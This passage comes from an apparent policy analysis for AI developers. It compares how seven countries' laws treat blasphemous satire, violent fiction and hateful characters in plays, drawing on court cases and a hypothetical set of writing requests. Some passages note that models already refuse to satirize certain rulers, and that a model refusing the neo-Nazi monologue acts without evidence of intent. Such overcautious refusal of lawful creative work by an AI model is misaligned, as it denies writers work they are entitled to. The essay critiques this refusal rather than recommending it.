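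Indonesia's new criminal code, in force since January 2026, partly relaxes the country's blasphemy law. The old article punished "defamation" of a religion with up to five years in prison, and judges used it in 2017 to jail Jakarta's governor for remarks about a Quranic verse. The new article focuses on hostility, hatred and incitement, and the maximum sentence is three years. But it still covers hostility towards a religion, not only towards its followers, and the code also punishes inciting someone to abandon religion. How much the change protects satirists will depend on how judges interpret "hostility".

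### The European Court moves from feelings towards incitement

The European Court of Human Rights long let states protect believers' feelings. *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994) began when an art cinema in Innsbruck advertised *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film that shows God as senile, Jesus as feeble-minded and Mary as willing to bargain with the Devil. The Catholic diocese complained, and the Austrian authorities seized the film before its first public screening. The court ruled six to three that this did not violate free expression. The majority reasoned that most people in the Tyrol were Catholic and that Austria could protect them from "gratuitously offensive" attacks on their faith. The dissenters replied that the audience would have been paying adults or near-adults who knew what the film contained.

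*Wingrove v. The United Kingdom* (1996) extended this to Nigel Wingrove's *Visions of Ecstasy*, a short video that hardly anyone had seen. It depicts the erotic visions of Saint Teresa of Ávila, including a scene with the crucified Christ. The British film board refused it a certificate because it might break the blasphemy law, and the European Court upheld the refusal by seven votes to two. The board passed the film uncut in 2012, after the blasphemy law was abolished.

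The closest European precedent for request B is *İ.A. v. Turkey* (2005), in which Turkish courts had convicted the publisher of a novel over a passage about Muhammad's sexual conduct. The European Court found no violation by four votes to three. The majority called the passage an abusive attack on the Prophet but noted that the fine was small and that the authorities had not seized the book. The three dissenters thought it was time to reconsider the earlier cases.

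In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously accepted the conviction of a seminar speaker in Vienna who had suggested that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies. The Austrian courts had fined her €480. The European judges regarded her comments as value judgments that lacked enough factual basis and could threaten religious peace. That reasoning suits a lecture better than a comic story, whose author doesn't claim that the events happened.

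*Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022) took a different approach. Dorota Rabczewska, a pop singer known as Doda, told an interviewer that the authors of the Bible were drunk on wine and smoking "some weed". Polish courts fined her for offending religious feelings. By six votes to one, the European Court found that this violated her freedom of expression, because the Polish courts had not examined whether her words could stir up hatred or disturb religious peace. Hurt feelings alone were not enough. Still, the judges distinguished the older cases and did not overrule them, and a European state that wanted to ban a comic novel about a prophet could still cite *İ.A.*

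### Paragraph 48 of General Comment 34

The UN Human Rights Committee accepts blasphemy laws only where they target incitement. Under paragraph 48 of its general comment, even such a law may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and may not punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. Section 295-C fails several of these conditions, as did the old English offence. The UN Secretary-General took the same view of blasphemy laws in 2024, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024).

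The best argument for paragraph 48 is that religions contradict each other. A Christian who preaches that Jesus is the son of God denies a central Islamic teaching, and an Ahmadi who reveres a prophet after Muhammad offends many other Muslims. The state cannot protect every doctrine from insult, so it has to choose, and it usually chooses the majority's. A law against hurting religious feelings formally avoids that choice, but it makes the offence depend on how upset people become, which an author cannot know in advance.

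Cox (2020), in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws*, argues against the Committee from the Covenant's own text. Article 19 lets states restrict expression to protect public morals, and in some societies reverence for a prophet belongs to public morals as much as sexual modesty does elsewhere. If a state may punish a love scene on moral grounds, it is hard to see why it may never punish mockery of a prophet.

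In *Religious Reason and Secular Affect* (2009), the anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued that many devout Muslims love Muhammad and model their lives on him, so a cruel cartoon injures them in a way that criticism of an opinion does not. But Mahmood doubted that courts were the right place to repair such an injury.

Both objections have merit, but they support limits on confronting people with insults more than limits on what a willing reader may request. Criminal law can do little for a believer who never opens the novel in request B. The public-morals argument could still apply to private reading, but only if the state met the Committee's strict test for restrictions based on morals.

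### Two Indian films and the limits of reading statutes

Two Indian films ran into trouble in 2026 without any blasphemy prosecution. *Jana Nayagan* stars Vijay, an actor who was about to run in an election in Tamil Nadu. Its makers accepted the film board's cuts and expected a January release. Then a member of the board's examining committee objected that parts of the film could hurt public sentiments, according to The News Minute's *Vijay's Jana Nayagan certified 'A' after 12 cuts*. ETV Bharat reported that the board cited both the lack of a military expert on the first committee and scenes in which foreign powers stir up religious conflict in India.

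On 9 January a judge of the Madras High Court called the complaint an afterthought and ordered the board to certify the film, according to LiveLaw's *Madras High Court Directs CBFC To Forthwith Grant Film Certificate*. An appeal bench overturned that order, according to National Herald's *Madras HC sets aside order directing CBFC to certify Vijay's 'Jana Nayagan'*. The board issued an adults-only certificate in July after 12 changes, which included muting abusive language and removing references to Vijay's party. By then the election was over and Vijay was chief minister. A complaint about hurt feelings had kept the film out of cinemas for the whole campaign, although nobody had to prove the "malicious intention" that section 299 requires.

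The *Satluj* case concerned a film about police killings, not an insult to religion. Its subject, Jaswant Singh Khalra, was an activist who documented killings by the Punjab police during a Sikh separatist insurgency and was then murdered. The film board reportedly sought about 127 cuts, according to Igrek's *South Asia music, film and screen media become a battleground* (2026). The makers then released the film on the streaming service ZEE5, which needs no certificate, but ZEE5 removed it within 48 hours. An unpublished government directive reportedly cited national security and law and order, according to The News Minute's *Why Diljit Dosanjh's Satluj was removed from OTT two days after release*.

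NPR's *How India's blocking of a film exposing real-life police abuses backfired* (2026) describes how Sikh temples screened the film in their courtyards after the block. The block came through a secret directive, which can hardly meet the requirement that a restriction rest on a clear law. This creates a practical difficulty for policy writers, who could not have predicted the block from any reading of India's religion offences.

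### Rulers and national heroes

Some states protect secular figures similarly. In August 2026 a court in Hebei province, China, sentenced the artist Gao Zhen to three years in prison, the maximum term for infringing the reputation of "heroes and martyrs". *Chinese artist Gao Zhen sentenced to three years in prison* (Movius, 2026) reports that the case rested on three satirical sculptures of Mao Zedong shown in 2009. One shows several Maos as a firing squad aiming at Christ, another shows Mao kneeling, and the third gives him breasts and a long nose. Police had confiscated 118 works from Gao's studio.

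China passed its law protecting heroes and martyrs in 2018, nine years after the exhibition. Gao could not have adjusted his conduct to a law that did not yet exist, so the conviction fails the first step of the three-part test, regardless of the art's content. Shane Yi, a researcher at Chinese Human Rights Defenders, told the Associated Press that Gao planned to appeal (*Chinese artist sentenced to 3 years in prison over satirical Mao statues*, ABC News, 2026).

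Thailand's lèse-majesté law, section 112 of its Criminal Code, punishes each insult to the king, queen, heir or regent with three to fifteen years in prison. Presenting a work as fiction gives little protection. In 2015 a Bangkok court jailed two people for two and a half years over *The Wolf Bride*, a student play about an invented king in an invented country. In 2023 another court jailed a man for selling calendars with cartoons of yellow ducks, which the judges took as mockery of the monarch.

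The UN Human Rights Committee objects to lèse-majesté laws too, and considers that a public figure's rank should not increase the penalty for insulting them. A policy that treats blasphemy laws as illegitimate but accepts protection for kings or party founders would need a reason for the difference. This matters in practice because models already refuse to satirize some rulers.

### Request B in the seven countries

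Suppose the story is irreverent but good-humoured, the writer intends to publish it, and nothing in it encourages hostility towards believers.

The story is lawful in the United States, and in England and Wales. Japan has no offence that covers it, and one of the country's most popular comics, Hikaru Nakamura's *Saint Young Men*, has Jesus and the Buddha sharing a flat in Tokyo. Germany almost certainly allows the story too, since gentle mockery does not revile a religion and the constitution protects art. A much cruder version might raise the same question as the Trier musical.

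In India the writer should have a defence, because good humour is hard to reconcile with malice. But a complaint could still lead to a police case and years of hearings before a court accepts that defence. India banned imports of *The Satanic Verses* in 1988, and the ban lapsed only in 2024, when officials could not produce the original order and the Delhi High Court presumed that none existed.

China has no general blasphemy offence, but its criminal law punishes publishing material that seriously insults the customs of ethnic minorities, several of which are mainly Muslim. In 1989 the authorities banned and destroyed *Sexual Customs*, a book that had provoked protests by Chinese Muslims. Publishing a story about Muhammad there would therefore be risky, whatever its tone.

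In Pakistan, a story about Muhammad could bring a death sentence under section 295-C, while mockery of another religion's prophet would more likely fall under section 295-A, which requires malice and carries up to ten years in prison. Section 295-C covers written words whether or not the author publishes them, so even a private draft is dangerous. Changing the prophet's name would not make the story safe, because the section also covers indirect insinuation.

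## Check violent fiction against criminal law and age ratings

In most of the seven countries, Request C, the torture scene in a horror novel, carries less legal risk than the love scene or the comic prophet. Most governments regulate fictional violence by setting a minimum age for viewers or players. Few make it a crime, and novels usually face neither restriction. The risk rises when police or prosecutors stop treating violent words as fiction, which happens more often to rappers than to novelists.

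### United States: violence is not obscenity

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. Legislators borrowed the structure of the *Miller* obscenity test. The ban covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, was patently offensive and had no serious value for them. The games industry sued before the law took effect, and the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (Justia, 2011).

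Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, held that obscenity covers only sexual conduct, and that a legislature can't add violence to the list of unprotected speech just because it thinks the harm outweighs the value. He found no long American tradition of keeping violent stories from children, which might have helped California, and pointed to *Grimm's Fairy Tales*, the *Odyssey* and *Lord of the Flies*. California also argued that games are different because the player takes part, but Scalia replied that this wasn't new, since children had been choosing the plots of adventure books since 1969.

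California therefore had to show that the ban served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. It admitted it could not prove a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, and relied on psychological studies, chiefly by Craig Anderson. The majority found that nearly all of this research showed only correlation and that the effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about as large as those of television violence, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced them too. Yet California did not restrict cartoons, and it let children have any violent game that a parent, aunt or uncle approved.

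The majority held that California had the burden of proving that violent games harm children and had not met it, but it did not find the games harmless. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result only because the law was too imprecise, and Alito warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it odd to restrict children's access to nudity more tightly than their access to depictions of torture. His complaint about inconsistency is fair, though a legislature could also resolve it by relaxing the rules on nudity.

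The ruling gives the novelist in request C more protection than the writer of the love scene. An explicit sexual passage may need serious literary value to escape obscenity law, but a violent passage is protected even if it has none. The majority gave cheap novels the same protection as Dante.

### Germany: glorified cruelty and the list of harmful media

Section 131 of Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) applies to depictions of cruel or otherwise inhuman violence against human or humanoid beings, but only if they glorify the violence, play it down, or present the cruelty in a way that violates human dignity. According to MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon*, the offence includes distributing such material or making it publicly accessible. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. In 1992 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the seizure of the horror film *The Evil Dead*, partly because the section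 then protected only human beings and not zombies. Parliament later widened it to include humanoid beings.

Section 131 of the *German Criminal Code* exempts reporting on current or historical events but not art. German judges must, however, read it in light of the constitution's protection of art. The result is comparable to Article 135 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), a similar offence that excuses depictions of extreme violence if they have reasonable cultural or scientific grounds. A horror novelist who wants readers to dread the torturer is not glorifying torture.

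A novel is more likely to end up on a federal agency's list of media harmful to minors. Adults may still buy a listed work, but shops may not sell it to minors or display it where minors can see it, and advertising is heavily restricted. In 1995 the agency listed the German translation of *American Psycho*, Bret Easton Ellis's novel about a banker who tortures and kills, and it stayed on the list for several years.

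### The United Kingdom, Australia and the power to refuse

In the United Kingdom, the Video Recordings Act 1984 makes it a crime to supply most films on disc or tape without a certificate. When deciding on a certificate, the British Board of Film Classification must consider harm to likely viewers and any harm those viewers might do to others. It can also refuse a certificate, which effectively bans selling the disc, even to adults. In 2009 it refused one to *Grotesque*, a Japanese film that consists largely of the torture of a kidnapped couple. A separate body rates most video games.

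Britain has no age-rating system for novels. The Obscene Publications Act can cover violence as well as sex, but prosecutors took no action over *American Psycho*, and a conviction over a serious horror novel is hard to imagine.

Australia has the clearest power to ban a violent work even for adults. If officials rate a film, game or publication "refused classification", nobody may legally sell it, hire it out or show it in public. One ground for this rating is that the work deals with cruelty or violence in a way that offends standards generally accepted by reasonable adults. In 2015 officials gave the game *Hotline Miami 2* this rating because of a scene of implied sexual violence, although Australia already had an adults-only category for games. By contrast, Australian shops sell the novel *American Psycho* to adults in a sealed wrapper.

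| Country | Film and games | Prose | Can officials keep a violent work from adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Industry bodies issue age ratings | Prefectures can restrict sales of "harmful" books to minors | No general power; console makers won't release a game that fails to get a rating |
| India | A government board certifies cinema films; streaming services rate their own | A 1956 Act punishes selling crime or horror stories that tend to corrupt the young | Yes, for cinema films |
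| Pakistan | Federal and provincial boards certify films | No offence aimed specifically at violent fiction | Yes, for cinema films |
| China | Officials approve films and games in advance; films have no age ratings | Publishing rules ban content that propagates violence | Yes, in every medium |
| Australia | National classification, with an adults-only category | Most novels need no classification | Yes, through "refused classification" |

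China has no age ratings for films, which makes its rules stricter than they look. A film can't be restricted to adults, so filmmakers have to cut any scene considered unsuitable for any part of the public.

### Why prose has fewer rules than film

The difference is partly historical. Governments began licensing films soon after cinemas opened, although print in Britain and America had been free of licensing for generations. In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed film censorship because films could be "used for evil", and it reversed itself only in 1952, in *Burstyn*, the case about *The Miracle*. The difference is also practical, because a board can watch a film in two hours but could never read every new novel.

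The usual psychological argument for treating pictures differently from text is that a picture affects people immediately, including children too young to read, while readers have to imagine the scene themselves and can stop. This is plausible, but the evidence in *Brown* gives little support to fine distinctions between media, since Anderson had found the same effects in children who only looked at a picture of a gun.

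A model that produces text, images and sound can turn request C into a chapter, a comic, an audio drama or a video. The chapter needs no certificate in most countries. A British publisher who sold the comic to children could break a 1955 Act against horror comics, which applies to stories told mainly in pictures. The Swiss offence expressly covers sound recordings as well as film. Few legislatures hold written scenes to the standards of a film board, so a developer has good reason to set separate limits on violence for each medium, with the loosest for prose.

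Interactive role-play is harder to classify. When the user decides what the torturer does next, the text works like a game, and a classification board might treat it as one. Under Scalia's reasoning, interactivity is only a difference of degree. Alito's caution seems more apt here, since the children in Anderson's studies were not directing a story that responded to their choices.

### When lyrics become threats or evidence

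A violent lyric can itself be a crime if a court takes it as a threat. In 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the conviction of the rapper Jamal Knox, whose song named two Pittsburgh police officers due to testify against him and described killing police. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), American prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat.

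Platforms make similar judgments with less procedure. Drill is a style of rap, popular among young Black people in London, in which performers describe local feuds in the first person. In January 2022 the Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a track by the rapper Chinx (OS), and Meta removed a 21-second clip from Instagram as a "veiled threat". Meta's internal test for a veiled threat requires a primary signal, such as a reference to past violence, and a secondary signal that the words could be threatening now. The primary signal was the lyrics' reference to a shooting in 2017, and the police supplied the secondary signal.

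The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) overturned the removal. The Board agreed that the lyrics referred to real violence but found no evidence of a credible present threat, and thought Meta should have given more weight to the bravado typical of the genre. Meta had also misunderstood the words "mash" and "bun", taking them to mean cannabis and high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". The correct reading is more violent, so the case against the clip did not depend on the mistake, but a misreading is a poor basis for judging what a lyric threatens. According to corrected police figures, all 992 requests the force made to platforms about music in a year concerned drill, and 879 led to removals.

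More often, prosecutors use lyrics as evidence of some other crime. The University of Manchester's *rap music is being used as evidence to convict children* describes research that found 68 cases with 252 defendants between 2020 and 2023. In October 2026 the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld Billy Barrino's life sentence for murder (Paul, 2026, *Rap Lyrics Deemed Admissible In North Carolina Murder Case*). Barrino had written lyrics in jail that referred to the victim and to his own brother, who was killed in 2021. Prosecutors argued that the murder was revenge for his brother's death. In Dallas, lawyers for the rapper Yella Beezy have asked a judge to exclude lyrics from his murder-for-hire trial (Duke, 2026, *Yella Beezy's Dallas murder case again raises the question*).

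Some rappers do describe real crimes, which is the argument for reading lyrics literally. Rowley (2023) reported in *Met has drill music expert to decode lyrics, Old Bailey trial told* that an officer told a London court Ryan Maqsood had rapped about a 2019 attack in which a 16-year-old suffered 19 stab wounds. Maqsood was sentenced to 27 years for attempted murder. No judge would exclude a defendant's written confession because it was well written, and it is hard to see why a confession in rhyme should be treated differently.

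In *Prosecuting rap*, Owusu-Bempah (2022) answers that realism is a convention of the genre and so proves very little. The drill artist Loski said at his trial that he had to sound as real as possible to get views. Owusu-Bempah examined 38 cases from England and Wales, mostly involving violence or weapons, and found that prosecutors had used music almost exclusively against Black defendants. Only one defendant had successfully challenged the admission of lyrics or videos. In a 2010 appeal, judges allowed a video as evidence of a man's tendency towards gun violence, although he had posted it six months before his arrest and it threatened nobody in particular.

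The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Overton (2026), in *Violent Music is Not Evidence of Violent Crime*, supports a presumption against such evidence but accepts that a detail known only to the murderer might be useful evidence. They mainly disagree about lyrics that show only what sort of person the defendant seems to be. In 2014, New Jersey's Supreme Court sensibly required a strong connection between specific details in the lyrics and the crime charged. The Maqsood lyrics might pass that test, but the 2010 video would not.

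England has not yet settled on such a rule. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Consultation on "gang" related offences guidance and musical expression in evidence*, which closed in January 2026, asked whether to rewrite or drop guidance that links drill to gangs. Ministers told peers they would wait for the outcome before deciding on a statutory limit, according to the Law Society Gazette's *MoJ cautions against proposed 'drill music' safeguard*. The Metropolitan Police began a programme in February 2026 to decode lyrics for expert witness statements. The College of Policing's *Analysing gang-related music linked to serious violence* (2026) lists the practice as "untested".

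A model asked for a drill verse has a version of Meta's problem, with even less context. Guns, boasts and slang are common in the genre, so they are weak evidence about the user. There is a much better reason to stop if the request names a real person, refers to a recent local killing or states a plan to send the verse to a rival. The distinction also matters to users, because a prosecutor could present a generated verse to a jury as if it described the performer's own life.

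### Request C in the seven countries

Suppose the victim is an invented adult, the scene is graphic but not sexual, and the novel is for adults.

The scene is lawful in the United States, whatever its quality. It is also lawful for practical purposes in England and Wales. In Japan it is lawful, and the worst likely result is a prefectural limit on sales to minors. It is almost certainly lawful in Germany too, unless the novel presents the torture as admirable, but the book could still be placed on the list of harmful media.

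An Indian publisher can probably sell a violent novel to adults safely, but the loosely worded 1956 Act could cover a book that consists mainly of cruelty. In Pakistan, the blasphemy laws would become relevant if a torturer quoted scripture, and the obscenity laws if a scene turned sexual, but the violence itself is unlikely to be a problem.

China is the least predictable of the seven. Its publishing rules do not define how much violence is allowed, so an editor or a website often cuts the scene before any official reads it.

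## Check hateful speech by characters and satirists against hate speech law

The playwright in request D despises the neo-Nazi narrator, who despises Jews. The legal question is whether a work expresses hatred of a group or depicts someone who does, and the same words can do either. John Kander and Fred Ebb wrote "Tomorrow Belongs to Me" for the 1966 musical *Cabaret* to show how appealing Nazism could sound. The British neo-Nazi band Skrewdriver later recorded it in earnest.

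### What each country punishes

American courts seldom need to separate an author's views from a character's, because American law protects most sincere expressions of hatred too. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that "revengeance" might follow if the government kept suppressing white people. Under that ruling, a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Threats are a separate crime, but there is no general exception to free speech protection for hate speech.

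The other countries punish more, though for different reasons. The table includes France because two of the leading European cases began there.

| Country | What the law punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Incitement to imminent lawless action, but not hateful opinion | None for hateful opinion |
| Germany | Inciting hatred, attacking a group's human dignity, Holocaust denial (section 130); Nazi symbols (section 86a) | 5 years; 3 years for symbols |
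| France | Denying Nazi crimes against humanity; insulting people for their origin or religion | 1 year and a fine |
| England and Wales | Threatening, abusive or insulting words meant or likely to stir up racial hatred | 7 years |
| India | Promoting enmity between religious, racial or other groups | 3 years, or 5 in a place of worship |
| Pakistan | Preparing or spreading electronic material likely to advance interfaith, sectarian or racial hatred | 7 years |
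| Japan | Nothing nationally, since a 2016 Act condemns hate speech without penalties; the city of Kawasaki fines repeat offenders | 500,000 yen in Kawasaki |
| China | Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination, in serious cases | 10 years |

Of the seven comparison countries, only Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime in itself. A neo-Nazi narrator may well deny the Holocaust, so a playwright in Germany who writes one has to know how the law treats art. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked the European Union second for free expression but objected to the breadth of its hate speech rules.

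### How German law makes room for art

Section 86a of Germany's Criminal Code bans public use of Nazi symbols such as swastikas, SS runes and the slogan "Sieg Heil". *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a paper from the German parliament's research service, explains that a person can break this law without sympathy for Nazism, because its purpose is to keep the symbols taboo. Courts make an exception if opposition to Nazism is unmistakable at first glance. Merchandise showing crossed-out swastikas met that standard, but a drawing that combined the EU flag with a swastika did not, nor did a cartoon of an apparently Israeli soldier whose reflection wore a swastika armband. A Bavarian court reasoned in the cartoon's case that a picture designed to make viewers think for longer can't make its opposition clear at once. Legal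 commentators conclude that irony and elaborate metaphor may fail for the same reason.

The Code also has a "social adequacy" clause, which limits the harm this rule would otherwise do to art. It exempts uses that serve art, science, teaching, civic education or reporting on history and current events, so a play too subtle to pass the first-glance test can still qualify. The clause also covers section 130's offences of denying the Holocaust and glorifying Nazi rule, but not its basic offence of inciting hatred. An artist charged with that offence has to rely directly on the constitution's guarantee of artistic freedom.

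A German Federal Court of Justice ruling on a far-right rapper, BGH (2018), shows how strong that guarantee is and where it ends. A lower court had fined him 1,500 euros over a video that insulted the Federal Republic and celebrated "the Reich". The federal judges overturned his conviction for disparaging the state. They held that a court must look for the core message beneath the artistic form, and must give sound reasons for ruling out other plausible readings before it settles on a criminal one. The lower court had also counted his aggressive rhythm and punching gestures against him, although both are standard in rap.

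The federal judges found no legal error in the separate finding that he had glorified Nazi rule. They overturned that conviction only because it was tied to the other, and sent the case back for a new trial. They also suggested that the new court consider incitement to hatred, since one passage seemed to call Jews parasites and celebrate the pogrom of November 1938. If the song did mean that, artistic freedom would not protect him, because German courts do not weigh human dignity against any other right.

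### Wolfenstein and the unused exception

For twenty years, game publishers acted as if the social adequacy clause did not apply to them. In *Wolfenstein 3D*, a 1992 shooting game, the player fights Nazis in a castle full of swastikas. A Frankfurt court ruled in 1998 that the symbols violated section 86a, partly because children might get used to them. Publishers then removed Nazi symbols from German editions, while films kept showing them. In *Wolfenstein II* (2017), the player again kills Nazis, and the publisher removed Hitler's moustache from the German edition.

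Publishers had found it safer to delete swastikas from games than to risk prosecution. That practice ended after a dispute over *Bundesfighter II Turbo*, a satirical browser game in which caricatured German politicians fight each other and one of them forms a swastika. According to *Strafgesetzbuch section 86a*, the prosecutor declined to treat the game as illegal and called the 1998 ruling outdated because games now had age ratings. In August 2018 the games rating board, the USK, began applying the social adequacy clause case by case, although Parliament had not changed the law.

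### Lindon: when a character's words count as the author's

Mathieu Lindon's novel *Le Procès de Jean-Marie Le Pen* (1998) is about the trial of a young far-right militant for a racist murder. Its characters argue about whether Jean-Marie Le Pen, the real leader of France's Front National, shares the blame. Le Pen and his party brought criminal defamation proceedings against Lindon and his publisher. The judges had to decide when an author is legally responsible for what a character says, which also matters for request D, even though the charge was not hate speech.

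The Paris Court of Appeal examined the novel passage by passage, asking whether Lindon had really distanced himself from the words. Anti-racist demonstrators in the book call Le Pen the "chief of a gang of killers". The court found nothing in the surrounding text that distanced Lindon from the accusation, so it treated the accusation as his own. It reached the same conclusion about two speeches by the militant's lawyer, one accusing Le Pen of advocating what the murderer did and the other calling him a vampire. The lawyer is one of only two characters the novel presents favourably, and the court read the vampire speech as the novel's conclusion. But when the lawyer's boyfriend warns that party members beat up anyone who leaves, the court attributed the claim to the character alone.

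A French court fined Lindon and his publisher about 2,287 euros each. In *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found by thirteen votes to four that the convictions did not violate free expression. The majority thought the French courts' test benefited authors, since it had cleared one of the four passages. It accepted that courts usually need not separate fact from opinion in a novel, but considered the distinction relevant once real people appear. It also thought the passages could stir up violence and hatred. The conviction of the third applicant, Serge July, also stood. He was the publication director of the newspaper *Libération*, which had printed a petition in which 97 writers repeated the disputed passages in protest.

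The four dissenters objected that the French judges had "imprisoned literature in a set of rigid rules". They asked why the boyfriend's detailed story of beatings was treated as fiction while the demonstrators' slogan was attributed to Lindon. They also thought Le Pen's convictions for offences including incitement to racial hatred and physical violence gave the accusations enough factual basis. By their count, the passages the majority relied on came to three lines in a 138-page novel.

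The dissenters were right to object to the method, because it requires a judge to decide which characters a novel presents favourably and how seriously to take a speech. Literary critics often disagree about both. The method also favours authors who make their disapproval obvious. Request D should pass if other scenes show the narrator to be a liar or a coward. But a monologue has only one voice, so a judge who saw it alone might find no distance between the author and the narrator.

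### M'Bala M'Bala: when a comedy act becomes a rally

Exempting all fiction and comedy from hate speech law would protect people who use a stage to spread real propaganda, though it would spare judges from interpreting artistic works. At the end of a Paris show in December 2008, the French comedian Dieudonné M'Bala M'Bala invited Robert Faurisson, whom French courts had convicted of Holocaust denial, to join him on stage and urged the audience to applaud. A technician dressed as a Jewish concentration camp prisoner then handed Faurisson a prize for "unfrequentability and insolence", a three-branched candlestick with an apple on each branch.

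A Paris court fined the comedian 10,000 euros for publicly insulting Jews as a group. He argued that the sketch satirized the limits of free speech in France and mocked a proposal to have each schoolchild "sponsor" a child who had died in the camps. He also pointed out that the authorities had not prosecuted Faurisson for anything he said that night.

In *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights declared the applicant's complaint inadmissible. It relied on Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prevents people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. Once Article 17 applies, a court does not ask whether the punishment was necessary and proportionate. The court had previously reserved the article for explicit statements, but it held that blatant anti-Semitism disguised as art could be as dangerous as explicit statements.

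Several facts supported their reading. M'Bala M'Bala had introduced the sketch by promising to outdo an earlier show, which he said a critic had called the biggest anti-Semitic rally since the Second World War. He had already been convicted of racial insult. Nothing in the act mocked Faurisson's views, and some in the audience shouted that Faurisson was right. The judges concluded that the show had turned into a rally.

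That conclusion is convincing, mainly because Faurisson was a real Holocaust denier who received real applause. An actor playing an invented denier would have been a much harder case. The use of Article 17 is less convincing, since an ordinary assessment of necessity would probably have led to the same result while keeping the safeguard for less obvious cases. Guenfoud (2015), in *Dieudonné before the Strasbourg Court*, found the ruling mostly uncontroversial but had difficulty seeing when its reasoning would apply again. Guenfoud saw a harder question in whether a state may ban a comedian's show in advance because he might repeat an illegal speech. A model that refuses request D also acts before any performance, with none of the evidence the judges had about M'Bala M'Bala.

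### The Rabat Plan and what a model can know

The Rabat Plan of Action gives a more orderly way to assess incitement. It proposes six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime under Article 20 of the Covenant. The *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide, requires all six to be met. Experts adopted the plan in Rabat in October 2012, after regional workshops organised by the UN human rights office, OHCHR. The full text is in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013).

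| Factor | What a court considers | Request D | What a model can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Political and social tensions at the time | An anti-fascist play; local tensions vary | The news, perhaps, but not where or when a theatre will stage the play |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | A playwright, not the leader of a movement | Only what the user says |
| Intent | Whether the speaker means to incite hatred | To expose the narrator | The stated purpose, which it can't verify |
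| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are, and their style | Hateful words within a drama | Almost everything about the monologue, since it writes the text |
| Extent | Size of the audience, and how often and by what means the words reach it | A theatre audience, unless clips spread online | Very little |
| Likelihood | A reasonable probability of action against the group | Low in a theatre | Whether the text urges action, but not how an audience will respond |

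Request D fails the test for criminal incitement at the third factor, intent. Recklessness does not satisfy this factor, and Media Defence's *Module 6* notes that merely distributing hateful material does not either. A playwright who carelessly makes a narrator more persuasive than intended has not committed incitement under this standard.

The model can examine only one of the six factors closely, which is content. If it judges by content alone, it will treat a playwright and a recruiter the same way. A plot summary or the scene before the monologue gives some evidence of intent, although a recruiter could invent both. The text itself gives better evidence of the likelihood of harm. A narrator who rages about an imaginary conspiracy is ordinary drama, but a play does not need the address of a real synagogue and a date for an attack.

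OHCHR also distinguishes criminal speech from speech that may justify a civil claim and from lawful speech that still raises concerns about tolerance. Developers' own rules on hateful content can cover all three.

### Request D in the seven countries

The playwright here wants an adult audience to despise the narrator, and the theatre will stage the whole play.

American law protects the monologue and would usually protect a sincere version too. Japanese national law also allows the play. The city of Kawasaki's fines apply to repeated abuse of people of foreign origin in public places, not to theatre.

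England and Wales have an offence specifically for plays. A person who presents or directs a play commits a crime if they intend to stir up racial hatred, or if the performance, taken as a whole, is likely to do so. An anti-fascist play should be safe under that rule, and no prosecution can begin without the Attorney General's consent. If the monologue were posted online by itself, it would lose the advantage of the "as a whole" test.

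German law should allow the play, including swastikas on stage and a narrator who denies the Holocaust. In 2018 a theatre in Konstanz staged George Tabori's *Mein Kampf*, a farce about the young Hitler, and offered free tickets to spectators who would wear swastikas during the performance. Prosecutors accepted that this was part of the art. A poster in the street is riskier, because passers-by see the symbol without the play.

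India would probably allow a play about European Nazis. In 1988 its Supreme Court refused to stop the broadcast of *Tamas*, a television serial about communal violence around the partition of India. The court judged the serial's effect by the standards of reasonable, strong-minded viewers. If the play's narrator were a Hindu or Muslim extremist instead, someone would be much more likely to complain to the police.

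In Pakistan, the greatest legal risk is that a neo-Nazi narrator might also insult the Prophet Muhammad, because the blasphemy law has no exception for a villain's words. The electronic hate speech offence covers preparing material as well as spreading it, and the material only has to be likely to cause harm.

In China, the organiser of a commercial performance needs official approval. An anti-Nazi play fits the state's account of the Second World War as an anti-fascist struggle, so officials might well approve it. They would be far less likely to approve a version with a Chinese narrator who targets Uyghurs or Tibetans.

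## Decide whose law governs a generated work and who answers for it

A writer, the operator of the writing app, the developer of the model and the readers can all be in different countries, and the laws of several of those countries may apply to the same story. Terms of service usually name a single governing law, often California's, but that choice binds only the parties to the contract and not, for example, a prosecutor in Lahore.

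States claim authority over some acts committed abroad. Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016 extends to acts abroad that affect people or data in Pakistan, and India's Information Technology Act extends to offences abroad that involve a computer in India. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied German law to Holocaust denial that Frederick Töben had posted on an Australian website. But the police could arrest Töben only because he had travelled to Germany. To enforce a law, a state needs a person, an office, a bank account or a network within its reach.

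A policy writer can therefore work in this order:
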